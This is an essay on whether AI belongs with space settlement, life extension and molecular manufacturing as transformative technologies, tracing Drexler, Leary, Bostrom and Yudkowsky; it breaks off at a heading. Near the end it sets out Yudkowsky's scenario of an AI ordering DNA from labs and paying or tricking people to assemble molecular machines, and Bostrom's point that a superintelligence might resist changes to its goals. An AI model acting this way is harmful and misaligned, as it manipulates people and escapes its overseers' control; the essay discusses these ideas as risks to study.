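# Whether AI belongs with space travel, life extension and molecular manufacturing as transformative technologies

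## What the four technologies are and how they came to be named together

Futurists have long grouped artificial intelligence (AI), space travel, life extension and molecular manufacturing as technologies that could remake human life. Writers linked space travel, longer life and greater intelligence in the 1970s, and in the 1980s they added molecular manufacturing, which means building products by placing atoms or molecules in designed positions. The grouping suggests that the four are the same kind of technology, or at least similarly important. Whether that is true depends largely on which version of each is meant, since each has a modest form that already exists and a radical form that does not.

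### Modest and radical forms

AI is software for work that requires thought when people do it. The modest form is the AI now in everyday use, which answers questions, writes text and computer code, and recognises images. The radical form is superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain. Several levels lie in between. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky mentions artificial general intelligence, a machine able to perform any intellectual task a person can, and high-level machine intelligence, which could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

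People have flown in space since 1961, but only as visitors. In *The Colonization of Space*, the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill (1974) compared space exploration up to then to Antarctic exploration, with its short scientific expeditions that depended entirely on supplies from home. Space station crews have since stayed for months at a time, still on supplies from Earth. Even a crewed flight to Mars would be a visit if it carried all its own food. Space settlement, by contrast, means large numbers of people or machines living and working permanently beyond Earth. In O'Neill's version, they would live on the matter and energy they found there.

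Life extension, in its modest form, means treating diseases that become more likely with age, such as cancer and heart disease, one at a time. In its radical form, it means slowing or reversing ageing itself so that people live far longer. This hope dates back to at least the eighteenth century. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, quotes the philosopher Condorcet, who imagined a time when people would die only from extraordinary accidents or from an ever more gradual wearing out.

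The word "nanotechnology" causes the most confusion. Most of the work called by that name involves making materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre. In an early example from 1990, which the historian W. Patrick McCray (2012) recalls in *California Dreamin’*, two IBM researchers spelled the company's name by moving single xenon atoms into place. Molecular manufacturing would go much further. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who studied at MIT, proposed computer-controlled molecular machines that would put every atom of a product in its place. His assembler could build almost anything this way, including copies of itself, so a few machines might soon become very many. By 2005, Bostrom observed, worldwide funding for nanotechnology research ran to billions of dollars, but little of the work fitted Drexler's proposal.

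People who disagree about the grouping are often comparing a modest form of one technology with a radical form of another. AI looks like the lesser technology if a chatbot is compared with the end of ageing, but the greater one if superintelligence is compared with a space station. For example, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Luke Muehlhauser, also of Open Philanthropy, expects a universal cure for cancer to do far less for human well-being than AI able to automate most human labour. That is plausible, but a cure for one family of diseases is a modest form of life extension, while AI that could replace most workers is a fairly radical form of AI. The comparison doesn't show how the same AI would measure up against an end to ageing.

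Bostrom thinks that either superintelligence or molecular nanotechnology could radically transform the human condition on its own. He thinks nearer technologies, including anti-ageing medicine, genetic engineering and drugs that improve memory, could have a comparable effect only in combination, and as they mature.

### What "transformative" means

Karnofsky defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Muehlhauser applies the word "transformative" to any development that might cause a change of that size, so one can judge space settlement or the end of ageing by the same standard.

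Karnofsky chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions by asking what the most significant developments in history were, and whether a new development could compare. He expects that most causes a philanthropist might fund could not. In his view, both revolutions permanently changed the nature of civilisation, and new technologies and ideas largely drove them, which makes them fair precedents for a new technology. The standard is also not fanciful, because two such transitions have happened in roughly 10,000 years, the industrial one within the last 300.

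Muehlhauser tried to measure how much more the industrial revolution changed human life than anything else in recorded history. He charted life expectancy, income, extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE. Before industrialization, average global life expectancy may have moved by about five years, and even the Black Death caused no lasting change in it. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. Output per person, in 1990 international dollars, stayed between about 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800, then reached 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000.

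The ancient figures are rough, but the jump would remain even if the early income estimates were wrong by a factor of two. Muehlhauser also found no long-run measure of happiness or social ties. A more serious caveat is that he assumes, for convenience, that the industrial revolution was the primary cause of the sharp upward turn in these measures. He admits that this is quite plausibly wrong and certainly hard to prove. If historians cannot be sure of this, it will be even harder to credit a future transition to any single technology.

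People ordinarily use the term more loosely. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, partly because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also separates smaller effects from changes on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It places AI's transformation of business, which consultants already describe, far below that scale, along with the possibility that mass surveillance might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments.

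The definition specifies how large a change must be, but not how quickly it must happen. According to Muehlhauser, the largest gains in well-being took many decades to build up after the industrial revolution, so a technology could be transformative even if its effects came slowly.

Karnofsky adds a more detailed test, which AI could pass in any of three ways. It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, in 2016, at about the cost of employing people. A technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition. Or AI could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that drives it. The third way matters for the grouping because if AI did the scientific work behind molecular manufacturing, and molecular manufacturing remade the economy, AI would count as transformative because of another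 technology's effects.

Karnofsky lists other developments that might be transformative in principle. They include far better control over the human body and brain, which would cover life extension, and radically improved manufacturing, such as atomically precise manufacturing. He does not list space travel. The list is his own judgement, and he expects other people's lists to differ.

### From space colonies to the Extropians

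The ideas behind the grouping are older than the grouping itself. Bostrom recounts that J. D. Bernal speculated about space colonies, bionic implants and mental improvement in a single book in 1929. The modern version took shape in the United States in the 1970s, amid worries about scarcity. In 1972 the Club of Rome's report *Limits to Growth* set off a fierce debate about whether societies must curb their populations and economies to avoid running out of resources. McCray describes scattered technological enthusiasts, many with ties to California, who rejected such limits.

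In 1969 O'Neill asked his physics students whether the surface of a planet was the right place for an expanding technological civilisation, and he concluded from the calculations that open space would be better. His 1974 article set out an engineering plan for pairs of cylinders, each about four miles in diameter and sixteen miles long. They would turn once every two minutes so that people on the inner surface felt their normal weight, and mirrors would bring in sunlight. Builders would take their materials from the Moon and the asteroids. O'Neill thought this could raise the maximum human population at least 20,000-fold. The earliest dates he gave were 1988 for a model colony of 10,000 people and 2008 for the full-size cylinders. He put the cost of the first colony at about $30 billion, using what McCray calls several optimistic assumptions. Two of his admirers founded the L5 Society in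 Tucson, Arizona, to promote the plan, and named it after one of the points in space where gravitational forces balance and a colony could hold its position.

Timothy Leary, a former Harvard psychologist famous for championing LSD, combined space settlement with two other goals. After leaving prison in 1976, he began to promote what he called SMI²LE, for space migration, intelligence increase and life extension. The Outline's *Silicon Valley’s technolibertarian dream was invented by Timothy Leary* traces the slogan to *Terra II*, a book from his prison years, while McCray's essay points to the later *Neuropolitics*. McCray's *Timothy Leary SMI²LEs at Carl Sagan* shows that Leary had space ideas of his own before O'Neill's 1974 article appeared, so he did not simply borrow from O'Neill. O'Neill deliberately kept his distance from Leary.

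In *Space Migration*, a talk he gave in Tucson some time after the 1976 election, Leary explained why the three belonged together. "They emerge together", he said. He argued that certain processes appear suddenly and at the same time in the evolution of a species, as they do in the growth of an individual. His examples were radar, nuclear fission, psychopharmacology and genetic research, which he thought had all arrived at one moment because the human species was ready for them. This argument is weak, because inventions that arrive in the same few decades may share a cause, such as wartime spending or a larger scientific workforce, and no one can check whether a species is ready for them.

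Leary also had a more practical argument, that the changes depended on one another. Longer lives on a crowded planet would bring overpopulation and a nasty struggle over who got the longevity pill, so life extension had to wait for space. People who migrated to space without becoming more intelligent would only take their boredom with them. Living in space would in turn make people smarter, Leary argued, citing the changed outlook of some of the astronauts who had walked in space or on the Moon. His evidence came from a couple of dozen hand-picked men, with no comparison group. At most, the argument gives a society reasons to want all three changes at once. It does not imply that the technologies would arrive together, because needing more room does not give a long-lived population the ability to build rockets.

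Leary used "intelligence" chiefly to mean human intelligence. He spoke of activating unused circuits of the nervous system, neglected functions in the right half of the brain, and biofeedback, in which people learn to control their heartbeat and other automatic functions. His explanation does not include thinking machines. The writer R. U. Sirius (2013), in *Timothy Leary*, sees SMI²LE echoed in the Transhumanist Declaration of 1998, a statement by people who want to use technology to overcome human limits. It names ageing, "cognitive shortcomings" and confinement to Earth. The likeness is real, but it too is about improving human minds. Citing SMI²LE as an early claim that AI belongs with space travel and longer life reads a later idea into it.

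Molecular manufacturing and machine intelligence came to be named with the other two through people who moved between movements. McCray traces Drexler's path from space to nanotechnology. As a student, Drexler worked as O'Neill's research assistant, helped to organise the L5 Society and wrote about asteroid mining and solar sails, before turning to molecules in the late 1970s. His 1981 paper proposed that engineers design proteins to make molecular devices, which would then make a second generation of machines that could eventually build to complex atomic specifications. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) covered AI, life extension and space as well as nanotechnology. That same year he and Christine Peterson, then his wife, set up the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto. They recruited first from the pro-space movement, which they knew best. Silicon Valley programmers soon joined and gave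 money. Peterson thought they loved the idea of doing with atoms what they could already do with bits. According to Sirius, Hans Moravec, an early proponent of AI that exceeds human ability, had also spent time in the space-colony movement.

Life extension had its own link to Drexler's machines through cryonics. Supporters of cryonics freeze people at death in the hope that later medicine can revive them, but ice crystals do massive damage to the cells. Bostrom notes that molecular machines gave a more concrete idea of how that damage might be repaired. Some people also moved between the fields. The L5 Society's founders later drifted into advocacy for cryonics, according to a book review posted to a mailing list under the title *For your amusement*.

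McCray finds considerable overlap among these circles. Bostrom describes groups that were often isolated from one another until the Extropians, a movement devoted to pushing past human limits, drew them together. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of their magazine *Extropy* in 1988, in 50 copies. According to *The Extropian Creed*, it already combined life extension, machine intelligence and space exploration. They founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. At its first conference in 1994, according to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Moravec spoke on how robots would inevitably supersede humans, and Drexler also spoke.

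All four technologies then appear in a single sentence of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998). The sentence lists fifteen things that would speed a coming transformation of human life, including virtual reality, worldwide data networks and "swift electronic communications". More does not rank them, and a list that includes both fast messages and emigration from Earth is hardly a judgement about how large their effects would be. Readers have to select the four from the list themselves.

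There are now four competing views of that selection. Some people hold that the four technologies form a real group, as Drexler's book suggests. Others, following a 2003 argument by Bostrom, regard AI as the source of the other three. A more cautious group classes AI with electricity and the internet, and sceptics think the grouping reflects a shared hope more than shared facts. They disagree about how large each technology's effects could be, how far off each one is, and whether AI would bring the others quickly.

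## The case that the four form a real group

Drexler makes the fullest case for the grouping in *Engines of Creation*. The book moves from assemblers to thinking machines, space, medicine and long life, and Drexler presents them all as results of one new ability. In the foreword, Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, gives the starting point, which is that what people can do depends on what they can build. Some later writers named such technologies together for a different reason, pointing to machines that copy themselves, and others pointed to sciences that seemed to be merging.

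### One ability behind all four

Coal and diamond contain the same kind of atom in different arrangements, and Drexler thinks much the same is true of diseased and healthy tissue. In his account, people have always handled atoms in bulk, from chipping flint to etching silicon. Ribosomes in living cells, by contrast, build proteins one unit at a time, following genetic instructions, which shows that molecular machines can work. Drexler expected engineers to start with protein machines, as in his 1981 paper, and use them to build assemblers out of tougher materials. Scientists have disputed whether assemblers are feasible, but the case for the grouping concerns what would follow if they were.

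A single assembler would be far too slow to make anything large, so Drexler relied on assemblers copying themselves. He imagined a machine of a billion atoms that could place a million atoms per second, and so copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If every copy did the same, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. People could then reprogram the machines to make other things. In his main example, a vat of assemblers grows a rocket engine in less than a day, and the engine has over 90 percent less mass than a metal one. Spacecraft made of similar diamond-based materials would be about fifty times as strong, for their weight, as the aluminium in the Space Shuttle. Assemblers in space could turn asteroid rubble into more assemblers and then into places to live.

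Drexler applies the same premise to medicine, describing illness, injury and old age as atoms in the wrong places. Surgeons can see what they are doing, but their tools are enormous compared with a cell. Drugs work on single molecules but drift at random. A cell repair machine, about the size of a bacterium or a virus, would combine the surgeon's control with the drug's small scale. It would enter a cell, identify damaged molecules by comparing them with a database, and rebuild them. To correct mutations, it could compare the same stretch of DNA from three cells and change any letter that disagreed with the other two. Even if one letter in a million had changed in each cell, the method would fail at a given spot about once in a trillion times. Drexler regards ageing as damage like any other, so he concludes that such machines could restore youthful health and maintain it almost indefinitely.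 They could not restore memories once the brain structures that held them were gone.

Assemblers would help AI by building much smaller and faster computers, and by letting researchers map the brain in molecular detail and copy its structure in faster materials. Drexler wrote that this copying "seems guaranteed to work", because engineers could reproduce a brain's wiring without understanding how it thinks. He was less sure that anyone could program intelligence directly, which he thought would take new science.

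AI would also help create assemblers. Drexler distinguishes technical AI, which does engineering and science, from social AI, which converses with people as a human would. Technical AI would design molecular machines and test them in simulation, so assemblers would come sooner. The advance that followed would also be larger, because engineers would have more designs ready by the time anyone could build them. His main evidence is EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat at Stanford that could improve its own rules of thumb. In 1981 EURISKO and Lenat designed a fleet that won the national tournament of a naval war game, although nobody on the project had played it.

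The win is weak evidence that molecular engineering can be automated. The game had a complete rulebook, a simulator could play out any battle, and Lenat credited himself with about 60 percent of the result. Molecules are much harder to simulate. As Drexler acknowledged, the best programs of 1986 could not predict how a long natural protein would fold, though AI has since largely solved that problem.

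Drexler also argued that assemblers would speed up AI, which would in turn speed up engineering and medicine. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than signals in nerves, so he estimated that an AI with assembler-built hardware could do a human engineer's year of design work in about ten seconds. He applied the same ratio to medicine. If people would need a million years to develop advanced cell repair machines, even with assembler-built instruments, such an AI would need one year.

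Together, these points make a serious argument. They explain why someone who expected assemblers would also expect long life and cheap space travel, and they give a mechanism for each. But the four technologies would not help one another equally. Molecular manufacturing and AI would each contribute to everything else in the group, and space travel would provide room, raw materials and sunlight. Life extension would contribute very little. The nearest thing to a contribution in Drexler's chapters on medicine is biostasis, a reversible halt to the body's chemistry, which might help astronauts endure long voyages.

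Some of the links are also weaker than they look. Drexler thought people could settle space without assemblers. He wrote that they could conquer space with the technology of the 1960s, and cited Boeing studies in which a fleet of fully reusable shuttles, run like airliners, cut the cost of reaching orbit at least fiftyfold. He expected this route to take decades, and expected assemblers and automated engineering to overtake it. So space settlement depends on assemblers only for speed and lower cost.

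AI has turned out to need assemblers even less. Looking back after twenty years, Drexler (2006) wrote in *Engines of Creation 2.0* that major advances in space still required a revolution in how people build spacecraft, but that machine intelligence required "new ideas". AI has since become vastly more capable on chips that manufacturers still make by projecting patterns onto silicon, the bulk technology he wanted to replace. Better hardware helped a great deal, but it did not require molecular manufacturing.

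Even if all the links held, they would show only that the technologies affect one another. Railways needed steel, and steelmakers needed railways to carry coal and ore, but one cannot tell from this which of the two changed human life more.

### Machines that copy themselves

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, grouped new technologies by a shared danger. Joy (2000) warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots can all self-replicate, so one can become many, while a bomb explodes only once. He also feared that individuals or small groups would one day be able to cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, whereas building a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and closely guarded information. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

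Self-replication, unlike mutual dependence, has some bearing on size. Something that doubles can start in one laboratory and spread everywhere, as Drexler's 68 billion machines illustrate. If all four technologies had this property, it would be a good reason to separate them from ordinary inventions.

AI is the clearest case, since anyone with the files can copy software at almost no cost. Joy himself played this down. After 25 years of working on computer networks, he thought runaway copying there was mostly a nuisance that at worst disabled a machine or took down a network. He was more worried about intelligent robots that could build others. That was a fair judgement about the computer viruses of 2000, but when a program can do skilled work, every running copy adds another worker's labour. Hardware limits this, because copying a program does not copy the chips and power stations it needs.

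Molecular manufacturing had the property in its original form, but Drexler removed it after further study convinced him that tiny self-replicating machines would be needlessly complex and inefficient. He instead proposed desktop factories, and estimated that a 10-kilogram factory could make 10 kilograms of products in a few hours or less. If those products could include the parts of another factory, output might still double very quickly. But people would have to decide to build each new factory, so this is closer to rapid industrial growth than to the runaway copying that Joy feared.

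Space travel fits only in the special case of von Neumann probes, which Joy mentions. These hypothetical spacecraft would travel between stars and copy themselves along the way. Rockets and space stations don't copy themselves, and O'Neill's cylinders wouldn't either. Even a von Neumann probe's ability to copy itself would come from robotics and manufacturing, because a machine that could build a copy of itself from an asteroid could presumably do so from rocks on Earth.

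Life extension does not fit at all. A drug that slowed ageing would not copy itself, so someone would have to make each new dose. Self-copying assemblers might build cell repair machines, but those machines would not need to copy themselves inside the body. Joy lists longer life among the benefits that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could together bring, not as one of his dangerous technologies.

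So self-replication defines a real group, but not the group of four. It also doesn't guarantee a large effect. Bacteria copy themselves about as fast as Drexler's imagined assemblers, but they run out of food before they can cover the planet. The size of the effect depends on what stops the copying and what the copies can do before then.

### Technologies that converge

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts prompted Joy's essay, uses the same trio of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and by robotics he chiefly means AI. He expects them together because of a general pattern of growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argues that technological change is exponential, so a measure such as computing power grows by a constant factor in each period. He considers this a feature of any evolutionary process, including technology, and finds it in many fields. In *The 21st Century*,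 he presents nanotechnology as the inevitable result of one such trend, the shrinking of devices. He estimates that devices were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, or about 175 by volume, with similar rates in electronics and mechanical systems.

If one trend drove all four technologies, they might well mature at around the same time, and the grouping would rest on more than a resemblance. But Kurzweil's trend is about things that improve as they shrink, such as computer chips and instruments that read DNA. A crewed spacecraft can't shrink in the same way because it has to carry people. Drexler himself wrote in 2006 that DNA and microelectronic technologies had improved their basic capabilities more than a billionfold in fifty years, while cars, aircraft and houses had changed only moderately. On ageing, he had conceded in 1986 that sanitation and drugs had helped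 more people reach old age without much increasing the basic human life span. He expected progress at the molecular scale to transform larger technologies once it passed a certain threshold. That may be right, but it is a prediction, and so far the two kinds of technology have improved at very different speeds.

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to the whole style of argument. Supporters of the singularity use the term for a point at which self-improving machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes extremely fast. Nordmann complains that their story derives superintelligence, healing nanorobots and direct communication between minds from the single idea of exponential growth, and he calls the story sweeping, dramatic, simple and wrong.

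The US government's version of convergence relied less on growth curves. In June 2002 it published *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 400-page report edited by Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge. Its four fields were nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC). *Progress in convergence* (Bainbridge and Roco, 2006) traces the idea to a National Science Foundation conference in 2000 on the effects of nanotechnology on society, where participants reported that the new ability to measure, manipulate and organise matter at the nanoscale was revolutionising science and technology. According to The Ecologist's *Future Perfect?*, Jim Spohrer of IBM expected scientists to manipulate the basic units of all four fields (atoms, genes, bits and neurons) at the same time.

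Like Drexler's argument, this one starts from control over very small things, but it has the advantage of not depending on assemblers. Biologists already use computers to study genes, and engineers connect electronics to nerves, so some convergence of this kind is under way.

The four NBIC fields only partly match the four technologies. Information technology and cognitive science cover AI, and biotechnology covers much of life extension. Nanotechnology is on the list, but in Washington at the time the word did not usually mean molecular manufacturing. Drexler recalls that the founding organisers of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the main US research programme, would not invite any speakers or spend any money on the idea. Space travel is not on the list. The New Atlantis' *Carried Away with Convergence*, a hostile review of the report, mentions speed-of-light travel alongside instant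 learning and self-directed evolution, but only as something the merging sciences might one day make possible.

The physicist Richard Jones, who has advised a British research council on nanotechnology, observes in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture* (2008) that people who hope to end scarcity, death and bodily imperfection expect molecular nanotechnology to accomplish all three. This makes the group's unity a weakness, because a flaw in that one technology would undermine everything that depends on it. Jones does think that tiny machines could repair and improve the body, but he expects them to be much more like living things than like robots. He makes the same distinction in *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*, calling the vision of nanobots flawed but seeing huge promise in nanomedicine. On this view, medicine could make great progress at the molecular scale without bringing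 cheap spacecraft or universal manufacturing any closer.

Jones has also accused transhumanists of technological determinism, the belief that technology follows a set course whatever people choose. The transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco (2015), in *The Marxist and Christian Roots of Transhumanism*, calls the charge a "tired old strawman" and agrees with another writer that determinism is only one variety of transhumanism. In a comment on *Transhumanism*, a page introducing Jones's collected essays on the subject, Prisco adds that he does not believe the most visionary technologies are imminent. This is a fair defence of transhumanists in general, but it does not help the argument from exponential growth, because someone who gives up the idea of a set course also gives up Kurzweil's reason for expecting the technologies to arrive together.

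A better reply is that Jones's criticism applies to only one design. The Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?*, a response to his 2008 article, discusses whether the field will lead to diamond-like robots built by nanofactories or to "soft" machines that imitate biology. If soft machines worked well enough, people would still gain precise control over matter, and the link between that control and longer life would still hold.

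The reply might not save the links to space and computing. Drexler wanted to move beyond biological materials because protein machines stop working when they dry out, freeze or cook. Such machines might repair a cell, which is warm and wet, but they could hardly work on an asteroid. Drexler proposed using soft machines to build hard ones, but then the argument again depends on the kind of machine that Jones doubts.

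### Four basic limits

Another, simpler reason to group the four, which needs no theory of how they are connected, is that each would lift a basic limit on human life. AI would lift a limit on thought, molecular manufacturing on what people can make from matter, life extension on lifespan, and space settlement on where people can live. Drexler comes close to this argument when he compares the four with events in the history of life. He calls assemblers a revolution without parallel since the first ribosomes, the spread of life beyond Earth a step without parallel since life spread beyond the seas, and mind in machines a step without parallel since mind emerged in primates. He sees no parallel at all for the remaking of human bodies.

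This description fits all four better than self-replication or convergence does. Only AI is a slightly awkward case. A person who consults a superintelligence still has the same brain, so AI would bypass the limit on human thought without removing it. Leary's "intelligence increase" fits better, because he wanted to change the human mind.

But a step can be unprecedented and still not matter very much. Nobody had walked on the Moon before 1969, yet Drexler calls the Apollo programme "a hollow stunt" at its core. The aeroplane is a harder case, because it let millions of people fly. In his foreword, Minsky nevertheless ranks it below the railway and the car, reasoning that they had cut journeys from weeks to days while aeroplanes only cut them from days to hours.

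Minsky's comparison suggests that the argument from limits leaves out how much each limit holds people back and what they could do without it. Ageing weakens everyone who lives long enough, but few people today feel held back by having only one planet. Over a very long future, having only one planet might become the more serious limit. Drexler estimated that the space near Earth has room for lands with a million times Earth's area, which would matter a great deal to a civilisation that had filled its planet. Knowing that life extension and space travel both lift a basic limit does not settle which would matter more, or to whom.

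Minsky estimates the size of the effect for only two of the four technologies. He thought nanotechnology could affect people's material existence more than either the harnessing of electricity or the replacement of sticks and stones by metals and cements. He could find only two earlier inventions, language and writing, to compare with AI in its effect on how people think. He does not say which of the two technologies would matter more overall. His foreword mentions better spacecraft and the reversal of ageing only as things people could achieve once they could stack atoms.

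The group also looks this way in Drexler's book, with molecular manufacturing at the centre and much of the rest depending on it. Many people still saw things this way at the end of the twentieth century. According to Globeistan's *Techno-pipe dreams*, nanotechnology then seemed likely to make utopias and dystopias possible, while AI "didn't seem to be getting very far".

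## The case that AI is the source of the other three

In Drexler's book, molecular manufacturing is at the centre and AI helps to bring it about. Other writers expect machines that think better than people to invent the rest. Molecular manufacturing, space settlement and long life would then be among AI's effects, rather than separate technologies to list beside it.

### From Good to Bostrom

The argument goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it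 was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out this condition, though Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes it. Good also thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive in the twentieth century.

Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, expected greater-than-human intelligence to speed up progress in general and to create still more intelligent beings in even less time. He compared this to the jump from animals, which adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection allows, to people, who adapt far faster because they can try out ideas in their heads. He also ranked AI above the other technologies. Without superhuman intelligence, he thought, other advances would amount to "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

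Bostrom (2003) wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the first superintelligence would probably soon develop any technology people can already foresee, along with many they can't. His main example is mature molecular manufacturing, for which he cites Drexler. He lists eight applications of it, including space travel (and von Neumann probes) and the elimination of ageing and disease. The others are very powerful computers, advanced weapons, fine control of mood and motivation, the revival of cryonics patients, realistic virtual reality, and uploading, which means scanning a brain and running a copy of its structure on a computer.

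In Bostrom's account, superintelligence develops molecular manufacturing, which makes space travel and the end of ageing possible. He places those two on the same level as virtual reality. Bostrom kept Drexler's links from assemblers to spacecraft and medicine, and added AI as the step before assemblers.

The argument's weak point is its middle step, molecular manufacturing. If the laws of chemistry ruled out Drexler's machines, no amount of intelligence could build them. A superintelligence might still design better rockets and drugs by ordinary means, but Bostrom does not discuss those routes. He does suggest uploading as another way to an indefinite lifespan, though he also lists it among the things that molecular manufacturing would allow. He gives little argument for the individual steps. He calls the paper's contents a "cartoonish sketch", and his website describes the paper as "some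 cursory notes; not very in-depth".

Bostrom gives more attention to how a superintelligence would differ from other inventions. It could improve itself by designing better hardware and rewriting its own code. Like other software, it would be easy to copy, so there could soon be many artificial minds. The step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. A general superintelligence could also take the initiative and make its own plans. Its goals need not resemble human ones. It might want only to serve humanity, or only to make as many paperclips as possible, and it might resist attempts to change its goals. For these reasons, Bostrom warns against predicting its arrival from the history of other breakthroughs.

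Some of these differences are less distinctive than others. Assemblers, as Drexler first imagined them, could also copy themselves, and the claim about days rather than years is speculation. But of the four technologies, only AI would have goals. People would decide how to use spacecraft, drugs that slowed ageing and assemblers, but they might not get to decide how a superintelligence is used.

### Which should come first

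If one technology can produce the others, the order in which people develop them matters. According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Bostrom similarly concluded that people would run the least overall risk by building superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible. If superintelligence is possible, he argued, someone will probably build it eventually, so people will have to take that gamble whatever else they do. If they build it first and it turns out well, it could protect them from other dangers, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, they will have to survive that and then face superintelligence as well.

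Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology a 10 percent risk. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 20 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, so the total risk is 28 percent.

But this assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If the extra years let researchers cut its risk to 5 percent, the chance of surviving both rises to 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent, and waiting becomes the safer choice. The risk could also rise with time, because molecular manufacturing would supply very powerful computers, which might let people build superintelligence before they understood it. "With great care" and "as soon as possible" can therefore conflict, and the argument doesn't establish how much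 of one to give up for the other.

The argument also assumes that molecular manufacturing could arrive without superintelligence. AI would then be only one possible source of the other technologies. If people would have ended ageing anyway, AI's contribution is to end it sooner. That could still matter enormously to everyone who would otherwise have died in the meantime, but saying that AI hastens the end of ageing is a weaker claim than saying that long life depends on AI.

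### Why tall buildings are different

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected directly to this kind of grouping. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that AI "does not belong in the same graph" as progress in medicine, manufacturing and energy. He criticized visions of the future that casually mix AI with skyscrapers, flying cars and artificial blood cells that would let people hold their breath for eight hours. He argued that skyscrapers don't start doing their own engineering, however tall they are, and that humans didn't come to dominate the Earth by holding their breath longer than other species.

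An AI that was good at designing AI would make its successors better designers too, whereas a taller building does not make its architects any better at designing the next one. A machine that only copies itself also lacks this ability to improve the designer. Drexler's assembler could make billions of copies of itself, but the last would be no better than the first at working out what to build.

In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls that he had himself meant to work on nanotechnology since he was eleven. In 1996 he came across the idea of the singularity and decided that nanotechnology "would only be a tool brought forth of intelligence". He also recalls being sure for a time that the speed of light would be no barrier to a superintelligence, and that any superintelligence would necessarily be moral. He later gave up both beliefs. People who argue that AI is the source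 of the other three technologies can easily repeat the first mistake by treating a limit set by physics as only a hard problem.

MIRI's essay *The Power of Intelligence* argues that people can imagine how someone might go to the Moon, cure smallpox or make computers, but find it hard to believe in a single trick that would do all three, even though human intelligence did. For the same reason, it sounds absurd to promise that one technology will bring a visit to Mars, a cure for ageing and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

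AI has since helped to deliver the proof, in November 2026, but not the visit to Mars or the cure for ageing. This partly supports Yudkowsky, since general-purpose AI did something that mathematicians had failed to do for more than 160 years. But a proof needs only reasoning, and a computer can check each step. Reaching Mars and curing ageing also require rockets, patients and long stretches of laboratory work, and faster thinking does not remove the need for them.

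Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter also sketches how an AI might gain the ability to build physical things. It would first learn to predict how proteins fold. It would then email DNA sequences to commercial laboratories that make proteins to order, and pay someone to mix the delivered proteins or trick them into doing it. The proteins would assemble into a crude molecular machine that could take instructions, and the AI would use it to build better ones. He imagined the deliveries taking about a week from the time the AI solved protein folding. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience that week as more than 19,000 years.

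AI has since largely taken the first step, predicting how proteins fold, but molecular manufacturing did not follow within a week or within several years. This suggests that protein folding was only one of several obstacles, and that designing a working protein machine is much harder than predicting a protein's shape. This evidence does not refute the scenario, which involves a far more capable mind than any that exists.

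Yudkowsky still thinks that AI could open up engineering at the molecular scale. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to his and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo along nerve cells at up to 200 steps per second. He and Soares suggest that smarter-than-human AI might design or repurpose machines of this size, and they don't much mind whether people call the result biotechnology or nanotechnology. This claim is easier to defend than Bostrom's middle link, because such machines already exist in every living cell. But it gives less support to the rest of the chain, because a protein that works in a cell would be little help in building a spacecraft.

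### Karnofsky's list of rivals

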